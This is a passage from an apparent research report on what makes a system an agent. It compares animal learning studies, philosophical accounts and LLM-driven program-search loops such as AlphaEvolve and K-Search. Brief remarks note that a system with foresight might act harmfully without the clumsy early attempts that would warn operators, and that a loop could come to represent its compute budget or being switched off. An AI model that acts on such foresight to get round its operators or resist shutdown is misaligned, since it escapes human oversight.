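which is how much more likely the reward $r$ is if the animal performs action $a$ than if it doesn't. Suppose pressing a lever brings food half the time and food never comes otherwise, so that $\Delta P$ is 0.5. The experimenter now also delivers food half the time when the animal doesn't press. The food is as good as ever, but $\Delta P$ has fallen to zero. Animals press less after this treatment, which suggests that they keep track of whether the lever makes a difference.

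An in-between system could store, for each turn, a forecast of where it usually ends up, and multiply that forecast by what each place is worth now. It would pass the devaluation test without tracing a route step by step. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes a test that this system would fail. After an agent has learned the shortest route through a simulated maze, the experimenters block the route, tell the agent that one square is no longer reachable from the next, and check whether it immediately takes the best detour. The stored forecasts would still lead through the barrier. Such a system has foresight by the definition used here, because it chooses by predicted outcomes, but its predictions go out of date just as the first rat's stored values do.

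Foresight always involves some valuation, because a system that predicted outcomes without preferring any of them would have no basis for choosing. But the valuation doesn't have to be a written objective function. Nausea or a full stomach changes how much a rat wants its pellets, whether or not the experimenter knows how. When outcomes are certain, the system only needs to rank them, such as water above worthless food, without assigning numbers.

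When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them isn't enough to choose between actions, as Arbital notes. Suppose the left arm now holds food only half the time and is otherwise empty, while the right arm always holds water. If food is worth 10 and water 6, going left is worth 5 on average, so the rat should go right. If water is worth only 3, the rat should go left. It ranks food above water in both cases, so its choice has to depend on how much better one outcome is than another, though no part of the rat has to compute that as a single score.

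This makes the two tests of agency more alike than they first appear. A devaluation experiment redirects the rat by changing how much it values food, without changing its skill at mazes. That resembles the retargeting test for an explicit objective, but the experiment doesn't find the component that holds the objective. It also doesn't establish what the rat's objective was. A rat that gives up pellets after being sick may now like pellets less, or it may have cared about staying well all along and only now learned that pellets make it ill.

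### Carlsmith's planners

Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. He prefers "planning" to "trying" because people readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but not that it is planning to.

He knows that some people doubt whether humans really predict outcomes and use those predictions to choose what to do. He answers that humans need only do something close enough to justify predicting their behaviour by assuming that they do, and he applies the same standard to machines. A planner may plan only some of the time. Its objectives may be complicated, short-term or different from one occasion to the next, and it may consist of many parts that don't plan. A system that only answers questions can also qualify, as can one that has no objective until someone gives it a task.

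Carlsmith thinks AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, three game-playing programs from DeepMind, meet this standard. MuZero even learns its own model of each game and uses it to plan. He also includes various self-driving cars, as far as he understands how they work. He excludes thermostats, balls rolling downhill, forest fires and robots that twitch at random. He is undecided about AlphaStar and about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A model that predicts text might do something like planning to produce it, but this may not be clear from the text alone. A language model that completes the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" has produced a plan, but it meets the standard only if it did so in order to promote some objective of its own.

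The "close enough" standard means he doesn't have to argue about algorithms, which is sensible given how little anyone knew in 2021 about the algorithms inside large networks. But it makes the verdict depend on which situations the observer has in mind. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes an example from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, about two players of tic-tac-toe. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a giant table that lists a move for every position. They play identically, so an observer who cares only about ordinary games can treat both as planners. But if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first player can adapt as soon as it is told, while the second will keep making rows until someone rewrites the table. This is the same as the devaluation test, except that the thing devalued is a completed row rather than food.

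Tables like that are possible only for small problems. With 30 yes-or-no features, a table would need more than a billion entries. Adlam and colleagues therefore argue that a system that succeeds across many complex environments must represent how its actions affect the outcome, rather than rely on a table. They also cite recent proofs that this kind of general competence requires a world model. But a system can contain a world model that doesn't determine what it does, so these results cover only the first part of the choice rule.

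### Weaker and stronger kinds of agency

Philosophers disagree about whether agency requires all this. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) defends a weaker requirement that a model-free learner can meet. On his account, an agent must produce some of its outputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how one output makes later rewards possible.

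His main example is Q-learning, a model-free method. After each action, the system adjusts its stored value by moving it in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s',a')$ is the stored value of the best action in the new situation, and $Q(s,a)$ is the stored value of the action just taken. Take the corridor that pays nothing and leads to a room where one action earns 10. On the first run the system learns only that the action in the room is worth 10. The next time it enters the corridor, the formula gives $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, so the value of entering the corridor rises towards 9. That is the number a planner would have computed from its world model. The Q-learner gets there by passing credit backwards through things that have already happened.

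Butlin contrasts this with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. During training, AlexNet labelled one picture at a time, and a program supplied the right label after each. Since its answers had no effect on which picture came next, it couldn't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin therefore denies that it is an agent, and says the same of language models trained only to predict text. Model-based learners do qualify as agents. One called R-Max keeps a table of what each action leads to and another of rewards, and calculates the best sequence of actions for a fixed number of steps ahead.

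*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learners have minimal agency, and that those that search forward using a model of their environment reach a second grade, because they can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. As Dung sets out the argument, a model-based system represents facts about what its actions lead to, those facts count in favour of the actions given its goals, and the system acts on them. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. On his more demanding view, acting for reasons requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. He may be right, but a machine can find a route to an outcome nobody wanted without endorsing its reasons, and Butlin's second grade already identifies the machines that can do that.

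Butlin's first grade of agency includes some systems that lack foresight and excludes some that have it. A Q-learner with a simple table of values qualifies, although it predicts nothing when it acts. A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied, such as a conventional chess program, doesn't qualify because it has learned nothing. Butlin also holds that if engineers used supervised learning (the method that trained AlexNet) to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour exactly, the copy wouldn't be an agent. He accepts the same of a perfect replica of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp. Judging agency by a system's history makes sense for his purpose, which is to explain what makes its behaviour count as success or failure, since that history can supply the standard. But it is a poor guide to what a machine will do, because the copy will do whatever the original would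 have done.

*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) instead treats the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency, a definition meant to cover both natural and artificial agents. An agent takes only one of the actions open to it, so a model that helps it choose must also cover what would have followed from the others. Adlam and colleagues describe the same requirement when they say that deliberation needs a copy of the world model for each option. This ability corresponds to the prediction in the choice rule. A heavily trained rat may know what lies at the end of each arm but turn left from habit. It would have the ability that Davoody Beni describes, but it wouldn't be using foresight on that run.

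### Purpose without planning

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, object to the emphasis on planning. They point out that people do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating first. If habits can be intentional, a model-free system might have intentions too. "System 1" is psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking, as opposed to the slow, analytical thinking of System 2.

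Ashton and Franklin support this with a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A model-free system has a reward function, so one could say that it wants whatever that function rewards. During training, actions that led to X became more likely, which might stand in for the belief and for acting on it. Ashton and Franklin suspect that this stretches "belief" too far, so they try another of Duff's tests, based on what result would make the action a failure in the agent's own eyes. A system that stores expected values can in a sense be disappointed, since the reward it receives can be lower than expected.

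Suppose the experimenter secretly replaces the food in the left arm of the maze with something else worth 10. A rat that went left for the food hasn't got what it went for, and if it has a world model, it can register the mistake. For a rat that has only stored values, received reward minus expected reward is zero. If the arm had been empty, the difference would have been −10, but that number still wouldn't show that food was missing. So the test can detect that a model-free system has done worse than usual, but it can't identify any outcome that the system intended.

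Ashton and Franklin come close to accepting this. They acknowledge that a model-free agent can't predict what its action will change, and conclude that we can call it intentional only if we consider it together with the environment that trained it. That may be good enough for a court. Some laws define an offence by its purpose, such as driving a competitor out of business, and couldn't be enforced against algorithms if algorithms couldn't have purposes. But on this account a system's purpose comes from its history, as it does for Arbital's pseudoconsequentialists. Human habits are different, because a person who drives to work without thinking can usually still say where the road leads, and take another one if it is closed.

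A better objection, raised in a reply to *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, is that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five seem fairly goal-directed even though their training was model-free. That impression could be wrong, and Hubinger guessed that it was for OpenAI Five. But "model-free" describes how engineers trained the system, not what a large network computes after training. Such a network may have learned to predict outcomes because that helped it earn reward. Ashton and Franklin describe a finished policy as something the agent merely looks up, which is true of a table but not necessarily of a network with millions of weights.

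The label can also mislead in the other direction. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* discusses the possibility that a model-based system works mainly by generating examples for a model-free one to learn from. A machine built this way would use a world model while learning but could then act on stored values alone. In both cases, an inspector has to test the finished system.

### Where to draw the line

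Shah, among others, thinks that habit and goal-directed thinking lie on a continuous spectrum, and much of the evidence supports him. Animals move from one to the other with practice, world models can be more or less complete, and a single brain seems to use both methods. The usual explanation for having both is that they require different amounts of computation. *Models of morality* notes that searching through possible futures can become impossible when there are too many branches, while looking up a stored value still takes little computation. A system that mostly relies on habit may therefore still plan when uncertainty or the stakes are high.

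Where a system falls on this spectrum can affect how much warning its operators get of harmful behaviour. A system that only repeats what has worked needs past results to work from. If it has a harmful way of earning reward, something like that behaviour has probably already occurred and earned reward during training, where its operators had some chance of seeing it. A system with foresight can take an action for the first time because its world model predicts a good result, just as the second rat turned right without a wasted trip, so its operators might not see any clumsy early attempts that would warn them.

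The difference isn't absolute, because a network that learns values without a world model can still give a high value to an action it has never tried if the action resembles others that led to high rewards. But this guess from similarity is likely to fail when success depends on taking several unfamiliar steps in the right order, which is when a good world model helps most.

If pseudoconsequentialism were the test of agency, natural selection, Q-learners and planners would all pass. That test suits someone who wants to explain why so many things in the world seem designed for a purpose. Someone who wants to know what a machine might do in a situation that neither it nor its predecessors have met should test for foresight instead, and then ask what the machine's world model covers and how far ahead it predicts. A self-driving car that predicts the next few seconds of traffic has foresight,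 but its model leaves out nearly everything its owners would worry about.

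## How a program search loop fares under both tests

This report has so far used the scheduler loop as its standard example of a machine with an explicit objective and no foresight. That description fits the simplest version of the loop, but it may not fit a single part examined on its own, or a version that uses a simulator instead of the test cluster.

### One round of the loop

Without its optional features, a round takes six lines of code:

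```
parents   = store.pick()
prompt    = write_prompt(parents)
edit      = language_model(prompt)
candidate = change(parents[0], edit)
score     = scorer(candidate)
store.save(candidate, score)
```

Novikov and colleagues give much the same outline for AlphaEvolve. Suppose the store holds one scheduler that finished 1,012 jobs and another that finished 1,000. The first line picks both. The second puts the two programs and their scores into a prompt, along with a description of the task and a request for an improvement. The language model returns an edit that lists lines to remove and their replacements, and the fourth line of code applies it to the better scheduler. The scorer runs the new version for an hour and returns, say, 1,019. The last line saves the new version with its score, and that version may become a parent in the next round.

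The scheduler loop drops any candidate that does worse than its parent. Real loops keep some of these candidates, because a search that builds only on its current best program tends to get stuck. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve. FunSearch stores programs in separate populations, called islands. From time to time it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from one of the remaining islands. Each prompt contains two programs, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by the opening line of a version 2 for the language model to complete. The model's weights stay fixed, so any progress the search makes must be in the stored programs.

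FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. There are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. The task is to choose as many as possible so that no three of the chosen lists add up to a multiple of three in every position. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each list a priority, and a fixed program went through the lists in order of priority and added each one that didn't break the rule. The search started with a function that gave every list the priority 0 and found one that produces a set of 512 lists. The largest set known before had 496.

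AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of code, and it needs only thousands of samples from the language model, whereas FunSearch used about a million. One of AlphaEvolve's results is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49, which nobody had improved on in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that use gradient descent to search for multiplication schemes, and one of those programs found the one with 48 multiplications.

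### Where to draw the boundary

*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that Flint's account of optimization doesn't settle which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment. In a search loop, the agent could be the language model that writes the edits, the loop as a whole, or the program the engineer finally installs.

The language model does very little by itself in each round. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) by default generate each candidate program with a single request to a model that has no tools for running code. The prompt may describe the objective, but the scorer is outside the model, and nobody has found a component inside the model that scores possible edits.

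The model may still have some foresight. Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with a prompt that asks for improvements to an image classifier. The model's reply first explains that a larger network with more regularization (a safeguard against memorising the training data) will learn more complex features and do better on new images. It then gives an edit that enlarges the network and adds regularization. This reads like a forecast followed by an action, but the text doesn't establish that the forecast caused the edit. An engineer could investigate by adding to the prompt that every machine in the cluster now has half as much memory. If the next edit suited the smaller machines before any of them had returned a score, the model would have used some knowledge of what its edits lead to.

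The loop as a whole passes the explicit-objective test because of its scorer. Nothing in it outside the language model predicts what an edit will do, and records of real runs suggest that the model's predictions don't help the search much. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of 100 rounds each from four such systems, not including AlphaEvolve. About 30% of the lines of code that the runs added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best final program was typically four to six edits away from the starting program, so most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score.

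None of this rules out foresight. A good planner also reverses decisions, and adjusting a number takes little effort and seldom breaks anything. But a system that could predict which edits would work should waste fewer rounds than this.

The program that a search loop produces can have an explicit objective, foresight, both or neither. Google's scheduling formula ranks machines by its own objective but makes no predictions. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started from a program that used gradient descent to reduce only the error in the multiplication scheme it was building. After 15 rounds of successful changes, the program was reducing a sum of several quantities, including penalties for large entries and for entries that weren't whole or half numbers. The outer scorer used neither penalty. It rounded the entries, counted the multiplications in the best scheme that each program found,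 and checked how often different random starts reached that count.

This is mesa-optimization as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, with a base objective and a different mesa-objective, but here anyone can read both in the source code. The difference is harmless and even useful in this case, because a scheme whose entries are already close to whole or half numbers still works after rounding. A loop could also produce a program with foresight. If the engineer asked for a better chess program and scored candidates by games won, the winning program would almost certainly search ahead.

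| What the boundary encloses | Explicit objective | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| The language model alone | None that anyone has found | Possibly, about the effects of an edit |
| The whole loop, with a test cluster | Yes, in the scorer | None outside the language model |
| Google's scheduling formula | Yes, the priority of each machine | None |
| An evolved matrix program | Yes, the sum it reduces | None |

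One could draw the boundary wider still and include the users, who give AlphaEvolve the scorer, a starting program and a description of the problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months adjusting what they asked of AlphaEvolve, because they discovered some of the constraints only after seeing the first results. A system that includes these experts has plenty of foresight and revises its own goals, but only because the experts do, so one has to leave them out to judge the machine.

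### Three kinds of scorer

Whether the loop contains a world model depends on what happens in the fifth line of the code, where the scorer runs.

For cap sets, the scorer checks the rule and counts the lists. If it returns 512, the set has 512 members. This requires no prediction, because the set in the computer's memory is itself what the mathematicians wanted.

Other scorers time a run on real hardware. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on code that multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's language model. The evolved part decides how to split each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the scorer timed it on Google's own chips. The engineers collected matrix sizes from actual use, used half of them during the search, and kept the other half to check that the result would carry over. The evolved code was 23% faster on average than the version experts had written,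 which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Each timing measures a run that has already happened. The engineers, not the loop, make the forecast that later runs will be just as fast. The same is true of the scheduler loop's hour on the test cluster.

A simulator, by contrast, computes what would happen. The one that scored Google's scheduling formulas estimated how well each would work without moving any real jobs. Peng and colleagues simulate a workshop with ten machines, in which a scheduling rule picks the next operation whenever a machine becomes free. The simulator runs 500 jobs to get the workshop busy, then records how late the next 2,000 finish. Each choice affects which jobs are waiting at the next one, so a score reflects the consequences of thousands of decisions.

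John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of search in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. She can carry the rocks to a balance one at a time, discard any that outweigh the reference, and keep the heavier of the current rock and the best one so far. Or she can weigh every rock beforehand, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, make the same comparisons between numbers, and then fetch the winning rock. Both use the same algorithm, but Wentworth calls the first procedure search in the territory, meaning the world itself, and the second search in a map.

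In the scheduler loop, too, if the engineer replaces the test cluster with a simulator, only the code inside the scorer changes. An inspector who reads the loop's six lines can find where the objective is but can't tell whether the loop searches a map. The answer may also vary between copies of one product. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, so one customer may time programs on real machines while another runs the same loop on a simulator.

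A good simulator of a cluster takes work to build, but people can reuse it for different objectives. It can score schedulers first by jobs finished and later by average waiting time without anyone collecting new data, just as a spreadsheet of rock weights can show which rock is lightest or which rocks together weigh ten kilograms. This makes the loop easier to redirect. If the engineer changes the objective, she can rescore every stored scheduler in the simulator, whereas on the test cluster each one takes another hour.

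But a map contains only what somebody put into it. One reader of Wentworth's essay observed that a spreadsheet of masses can't help you find the most beautiful rock. Similarly, a simulator that leaves out overheating will give a high score to a scheduler that overheats the machines, whereas on a test cluster the overheating would actually happen.

Other readers doubted that the distinction is real, since a spreadsheet is as physical as a pile of rocks and just stores the information somewhere else. The test cluster gives this doubt some support, because it is a real cluster that the engineer uses to stand in for a larger one, as a naval architect uses a model ship in a tank. The simulator also makes the distinction hard to draw. The loop keeps the programs that get high numbers from the simulator, just as it would if the numbers came from a stopwatch, and nothing in the loop treats them as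 forecasts about Google's data centres.

Whether a scorer counts as a world model therefore depends partly on whether anyone uses the winning program. If Google installs the formula that did best in the simulator, the simulator's output has served as a prediction about real machines and determined which formula those machines run. Otherwise, the loop has only found a program that does well in a simulator.

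### Planning by sampling

With a simulator, the loop closely resembles a simple method of planning, in which a system generates some possible actions at random, predicts the result of each and takes the best. Suppose the loop has produced candidates $a_1, \dots, a_n$. If $\hat{o}(a_i)$ is the outcome that the simulator predicts for candidate $a_i$, and $V$ is the value of an outcome, the loop selects

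$$a^* = \underset{a_i}{\arg\max}\; V\big(\hat{o}(a_i)\big)$$

The loop applies the choice rule for foresight with two simplifications. It compares only the candidates it has generated, and it uses one predicted outcome for each instead of a probability for every possible outcome. If the simulator predicts that three formulas would leave 3.1%, 2.4% and 2.9% of capacity unused, the loop selects the formula with 2.4%.

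The resemblance is even closer when the candidates are plans in the ordinary sense. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to problems such as planning a five-day trip from Seattle to Los Angeles and San Diego on a budget of \$800, with at least one Japanese dinner. A language model drafted itineraries, a program checked them against the requirements and described what was wrong, and the model then revised and combined the better ones. On a benchmark of such trips, Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 5.6% of the time with one attempt, and 55.6% of the time with up to 800 independent attempts from which the checker picked out any that worked. The evolutionary loop, also limited to 800 candidates, succeeded 95.6% of the time. Repeated rounds of generating, scoring and selecting can therefore solve planning problems, and can do so much better than picking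 the best of many separate guesses.

The loop still falls short in two ways. First, it doesn't carry out the plan. Google's engineers, not AlphaEvolve, put the scheduling formula into service, and Carlsmith's agentic planning involves executing plans as well as making them. In software, an engineer who trusts the simulator could close this gap by adding a seventh line that installs the store's best program every night. The system would then act in the world because a model predicted that the action would lead to a preferred outcome, which is foresight by the definition used here.

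The seventh line wouldn't give the loop the other missing element, a model of its own actions. The simulator predicts what a formula would do to a data centre, but not what would happen if the loop sent a certain prompt, tried a different parent or used up its computing budget by midnight. The loop picks parents by scores saved in earlier rounds, much as a model-free rat picks a turn by its stored values. So the loop could forecast very accurately what a scheduler will do and still not represent the fact that more computing time would let it test more schedulers, or that someone could switch it off.

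### Learning from its own effects

Butlin's account of agency doesn't require a world model, so the loop might satisfy it even without a simulator. The account requires that a system learn to produce outputs for the sake of what they make possible later. Unlike AlexNet's outputs, the loop's outputs affect its later inputs, since a program it saves in one round can appear in the prompt for the next.

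But the loop doesn't learn which outputs are useful in this way. Suppose an edit reorganises a scheduler to track how long each job has been running. The new version finishes only 985 jobs because its settings are still poor, but a later edit to the settings brings it to 1,080. A Q-learner would pass some of the credit back and raise the value of the reorganisation. In the loop, the intermediate program keeps its score of 985, and the strict version of the loop would already have dropped it. AlphaEvolve's store preserves varied programs, which gives intermediate programs a better chance, but only because its designers knew that they matter.

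The basic loop therefore meets half of Butlin's condition, and some extensions come closer to meeting all of it. AlphaEvolve can evolve the instructions in its prompts alongside the programs. If an instruction survives because of the programs it later leads to, the system is selecting it for its instrumental value. Novikov and colleagues also mention that other researchers keep training the language model by reinforcement learning during the search.

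*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment and keep an up-to-date representation of that environment which influences its decisions. It must also be goal-directed. For Bent, this means that its goals adapt to circumstances instead of being fixed optimization targets, and that it pursues them through multi-step planning and execution, "not just optimization".

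The scheduler loop does badly by this standard. Its trial runs have no lasting effect on the cluster, and the engineer installs the result. Its store persists from round to round, but it holds programs and their scores and contains almost no information about the state of the cluster. Its target is a fixed line of code, and it doesn't plan any of the thousands of steps it takes.

The demand for adaptive goals is hard to apply consistently. Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, although its single objective of cleaning earns it only the lowest level for goal-directed behaviour. Bent also gives the example of an inventory system that adapts its approach while keeping its core goal. The requirement is presumably, then, that a system adapt how it pursues its goal. If the goal itself had to adapt, the requirement would exclude a chess program, whose only goal is to win, and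 a machine that planned brilliantly to make paperclips but never reconsidered whether to make them. People worry about exactly that sort of machine, so for questions of risk, the useful part of Bent's standard is the demand for multi-step planning and execution.

### Is the loop an agent?

The best case for calling the loop an agent starts from how reliably it reaches its target. If someone deleted the ten best schedulers from the store, later rounds would probably find others as good. *Discovering Agents* proposes to call a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. The loop fits that description because it would start to favour different schedulers if the engineer doubled the memory of every machine in the test cluster, whereas a finished scheduler would carry on as before.

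This ability also seems to belong to the loop rather than to any of its parts. Novikov and colleagues ran a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier successes, and this version did markedly worse on both problems tested. The loop also finds things its users didn't expect. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit design for Google's next generation of chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described the design as counterintuitive yet efficient.

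However, nearly all of this is also true of natural selection. It recovers from disturbances, adapts when the environment changes and produces designs that surprise biologists. It is also Arbital's main example of a process that only appears to choose actions for their results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as mimicking natural selection.

The case against calling the loop an agent is that it uses little of what happens during a trial. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) quotes Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which objects that evolutionary methods don't track which states an individual passes through or which actions it selects. In the scheduler loop, a candidate may place 300 jobs well and then get a low score for the hour because it sends one very large job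 to the wrong machine. The scorer returns only the total, so the loop can't connect the low score with that one decision, and the next edit may change something else.

The loop also makes hardly any decisions. It runs the same six lines in the same order, and can't choose to test a promising scheduler for a whole day or to stop because further gains look unlikely. The language model has more freedom, since it can write any program, and in some loops it may account for most of the improvement. Pelleriti and colleagues cite a study by Gideoni and others in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems.

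The case against calling the basic loop an agent is stronger. The evidence for agency shows that the loop optimizes effectively, but none of it requires the loop to predict the results of its own actions. This conclusion depends on a few features that engineers can easily change. Applying it to a particular loop requires knowing whether the scorer measures a program's performance or simulates it, whether a person or code installs the winning program, and what the language model can do before it outputs a candidate.

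## Search loops that predict, plan and experiment

Engineers can give a search loop foresight without changing its scorer. The scheduler loop's scorer can still run each candidate it receives for an hour and count the jobs finished, while a new component predicts which candidates are worth testing. The idea is older than language models, because real tests have always been slow and expensive.

### Models of the score

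Bayesian optimization, a standard method for tuning machines and software, fits a statistical model to the scores collected so far. For each untested option $x$, the model gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a measure of uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. One common rule then tests the option with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the search favours options it knows little about. Suppose the engineer is tuning how long a scheduler lets one job run before it switches to another. The model predicts 1,015 jobs an hour, give or take 2, for a setting of 20 milliseconds, and 1,005, give or take 15, for 60 milliseconds. With $\kappa = 1$ the totals are 1,017 and 1,020, so the loop spends its next hour testing 60 milliseconds.

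An estimation-of-distribution algorithm uses a looser model. It keeps probabilities for the features of a good candidate, draws new candidates from them, and shifts the probabilities towards the candidates that scored well. If 80% of the best schedulers put short jobs first, about 80% of the next batch will too. Demski mentions these algorithms in *Selection vs Control* as real cases of a search that models its own scores. He adds that when tests require enough resources, it may be worth planning which ones to run to learn the most. Choosing tests is then a control problem inside a selection process, because the loop can't get back the computing time it uses on a useless test.

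Language models can now write such predictors. In *Janus* (2026), a language model writes short programs that estimate a candidate's score with little computation, and the system fits their parameters to the real scores it has collected. The estimates help the system choose which candidates to test. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) similarly uses a predictor to choose which of a language model's network designs to train.

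Loops that choose their tests like this have foresight by the definition used here. The action is running a test, and the loop chooses it because a model predicts a good score or a useful surprise. A loop with Bayesian optimization therefore passes both tests of agency, although its whole world model may be a curve drawn through past results. Since so little is enough to pass, it helps to ask what a loop's model is about. The possible subjects run outwards from the candidate in four steps:

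1. the score that a candidate will get;
2. the course of the search, such as which plans will pay off later and how much budget is left;
3. the scorer and the computer it runs on, as things that the loop's own actions could affect;
4. the outside world, including the people in charge of the loop.

A system doesn't have to take these steps in order. For example, a language model may have learned a lot about people and still be very bad at predicting how fast a program will run.

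### K-Search ranks plans before writing code

In *K-Search*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) wanted to produce faster GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once. Their scorer gives 0 to a kernel that produces wrong answers. A correct kernel gets 100 if it is as fast as an expert-written one, and 50 if it takes twice as long.

An ordinary loop may drop a change that pays off only after a later one, such as a new memory layout that a faster kind of instruction needs, and a small bug in the first attempt can make a good idea look worthless. K-Search therefore separates plans from code. It keeps a tree of plans in ordinary language, each attached to an existing kernel, and the language model gives every untried plan a priority between 0 and 1. The loop then repeats three operations:

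1. It picks the untried plan with the highest priority.
2. The language model writes kernels that carry out the plan, and the scorer tests each one, until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement.
3. The language model reads the results and revises the tree by adding plans, changing priorities and deleting plans that no longer look worthwhile.

One of the kernels computes attention, which a language model uses to relate each word to earlier ones. Attention has several parallel parts called heads. The tree began with three plans: handle the heads together, handle them separately, or split the work along the text. The language model gave the first plan the highest priority because it predicted a sixteenfold cut in memory traffic. The resulting kernel scored 34. The model then lowered the priority of handling the heads separately, and had deleted that plan by the 34th test. At the 42nd test,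 it removed the plan to split the work from the top of the tree and put a less demanding version further down, as an addition to the working kernel. The best kernel came at the 102nd test.

A rat that relies on stored values has to run down an arm of the maze before the value of that arm falls. K-Search, by contrast, lowered its estimate of an untried plan because of the result of trying a different one. It also revised its estimate of when an idea would be useful, which concerns the course of the search as well as a single score.

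Cao and colleagues describe the language model as a world model that predicts the next state of the search, but in their algorithm the model writes that state after seeing the test results, which is closer to updating notes than to forecasting. The model does forecast when it sets each plan's priority, before any code for the plan exists. These forecasts are fairly shallow, because K-Search attaches one number to each plan and doesn't simulate a series of future tests. By contrast, the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes systems in which a language model predicts the situation that would follow each action, and a search algorithm follows those predictions several steps ahead.

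Cao and colleagues ran each system three times on each of four kernels, with 120 tests per run. K-Search's average final score was 56.1, more than twice the scores of the evolutionary systems OpenEvolve (26.7) and ShinkaEvolve (25.4). On one kernel, K-Search scored 44.1, OpenEvolve 3.1 and ShinkaEvolve 27.9.

All three systems used the same language model and workloads, so the comparison isolates the effect of the search method as a whole. It can't show how much the forecasts contributed, because K-Search also has the tree and tries each plan repeatedly. In ShinkaEvolve's logs for one kernel, the vast majority of programs failed or gave wrong answers, and retrying might have fixed many of them. Nobody ran a version of K-Search that kept the tree and the repeated attempts but picked its plans at random. *JANUS* (2026), a different research system from Janus, also leaves the contribution of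 its world model unclear. It performed substantially worse on three tasks without the world model, but that version also lost the mechanism by which the system improves itself.

An equal number of tests doesn't mean an equal amount of computing either, since K-Search also calls the language model to revise its tree. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) addresses this sort of problem (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). *AVO* (2026) compares systems by time instead. K-Search needed 11.22 hours per task on average, longer than OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve. In the same time, AVO, which uses an autonomous coding agent to produce new candidates, beat K-Search by 33.0%, 38.6% and 22.0% on three kernels. So gains of this size don't require K-Search's way of ranking plans, which may not be the main reason for K-Search's gains.

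### WMLLM predicts, but does it choose by its predictions?

In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) had a language model design molecules. A scorer estimates five properties of each molecule, such as how hard it would be to make, and combines them into an overall score. In each round the model proposes a molecule, writes down its forecast of the five properties and the overall score, and calls the scorer. It then writes one sentence comparing the forecast with the result and proposes another molecule.

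The full system also trains the language model by reinforcement learning during the search. The reward for each molecule is

$$r = 0.8 \times \text{score} + 0.2 \times \text{accuracy of the forecast}$$

with both quantities scaled to a common range. This makes the model's training objective slightly different from the scorer's. A molecule that scores 0.80 with a forecast accuracy of 0.9 earns 0.82. A better molecule that scores 0.82 but takes the model by surprise, with an accuracy of 0.6, earns only 0.776. The training therefore rewards the model partly for staying with molecules it understands.

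Li and colleagues also ran versions without reinforcement learning to separate the effect of prediction from that of training. The table gives the best molecule's score, averaged over five runs of 3,000 tested molecules each.

| Language model and method | No forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one attempt per prompt | 3.966 | 3.935 |
| Qwen3-8B, one attempt per prompt | 4.088 | 4.150 |
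| Qwen3-8B, several rounds with tools | 4.071 | 4.329 |

Forecasts made little difference when the two models had one attempt per prompt, with one improving slightly and the other getting slightly worse. Over several rounds, forecasts improved results by more than twice the usual variation between runs, which is the clearest evidence in *WMLLM* that asking for predictions helps.

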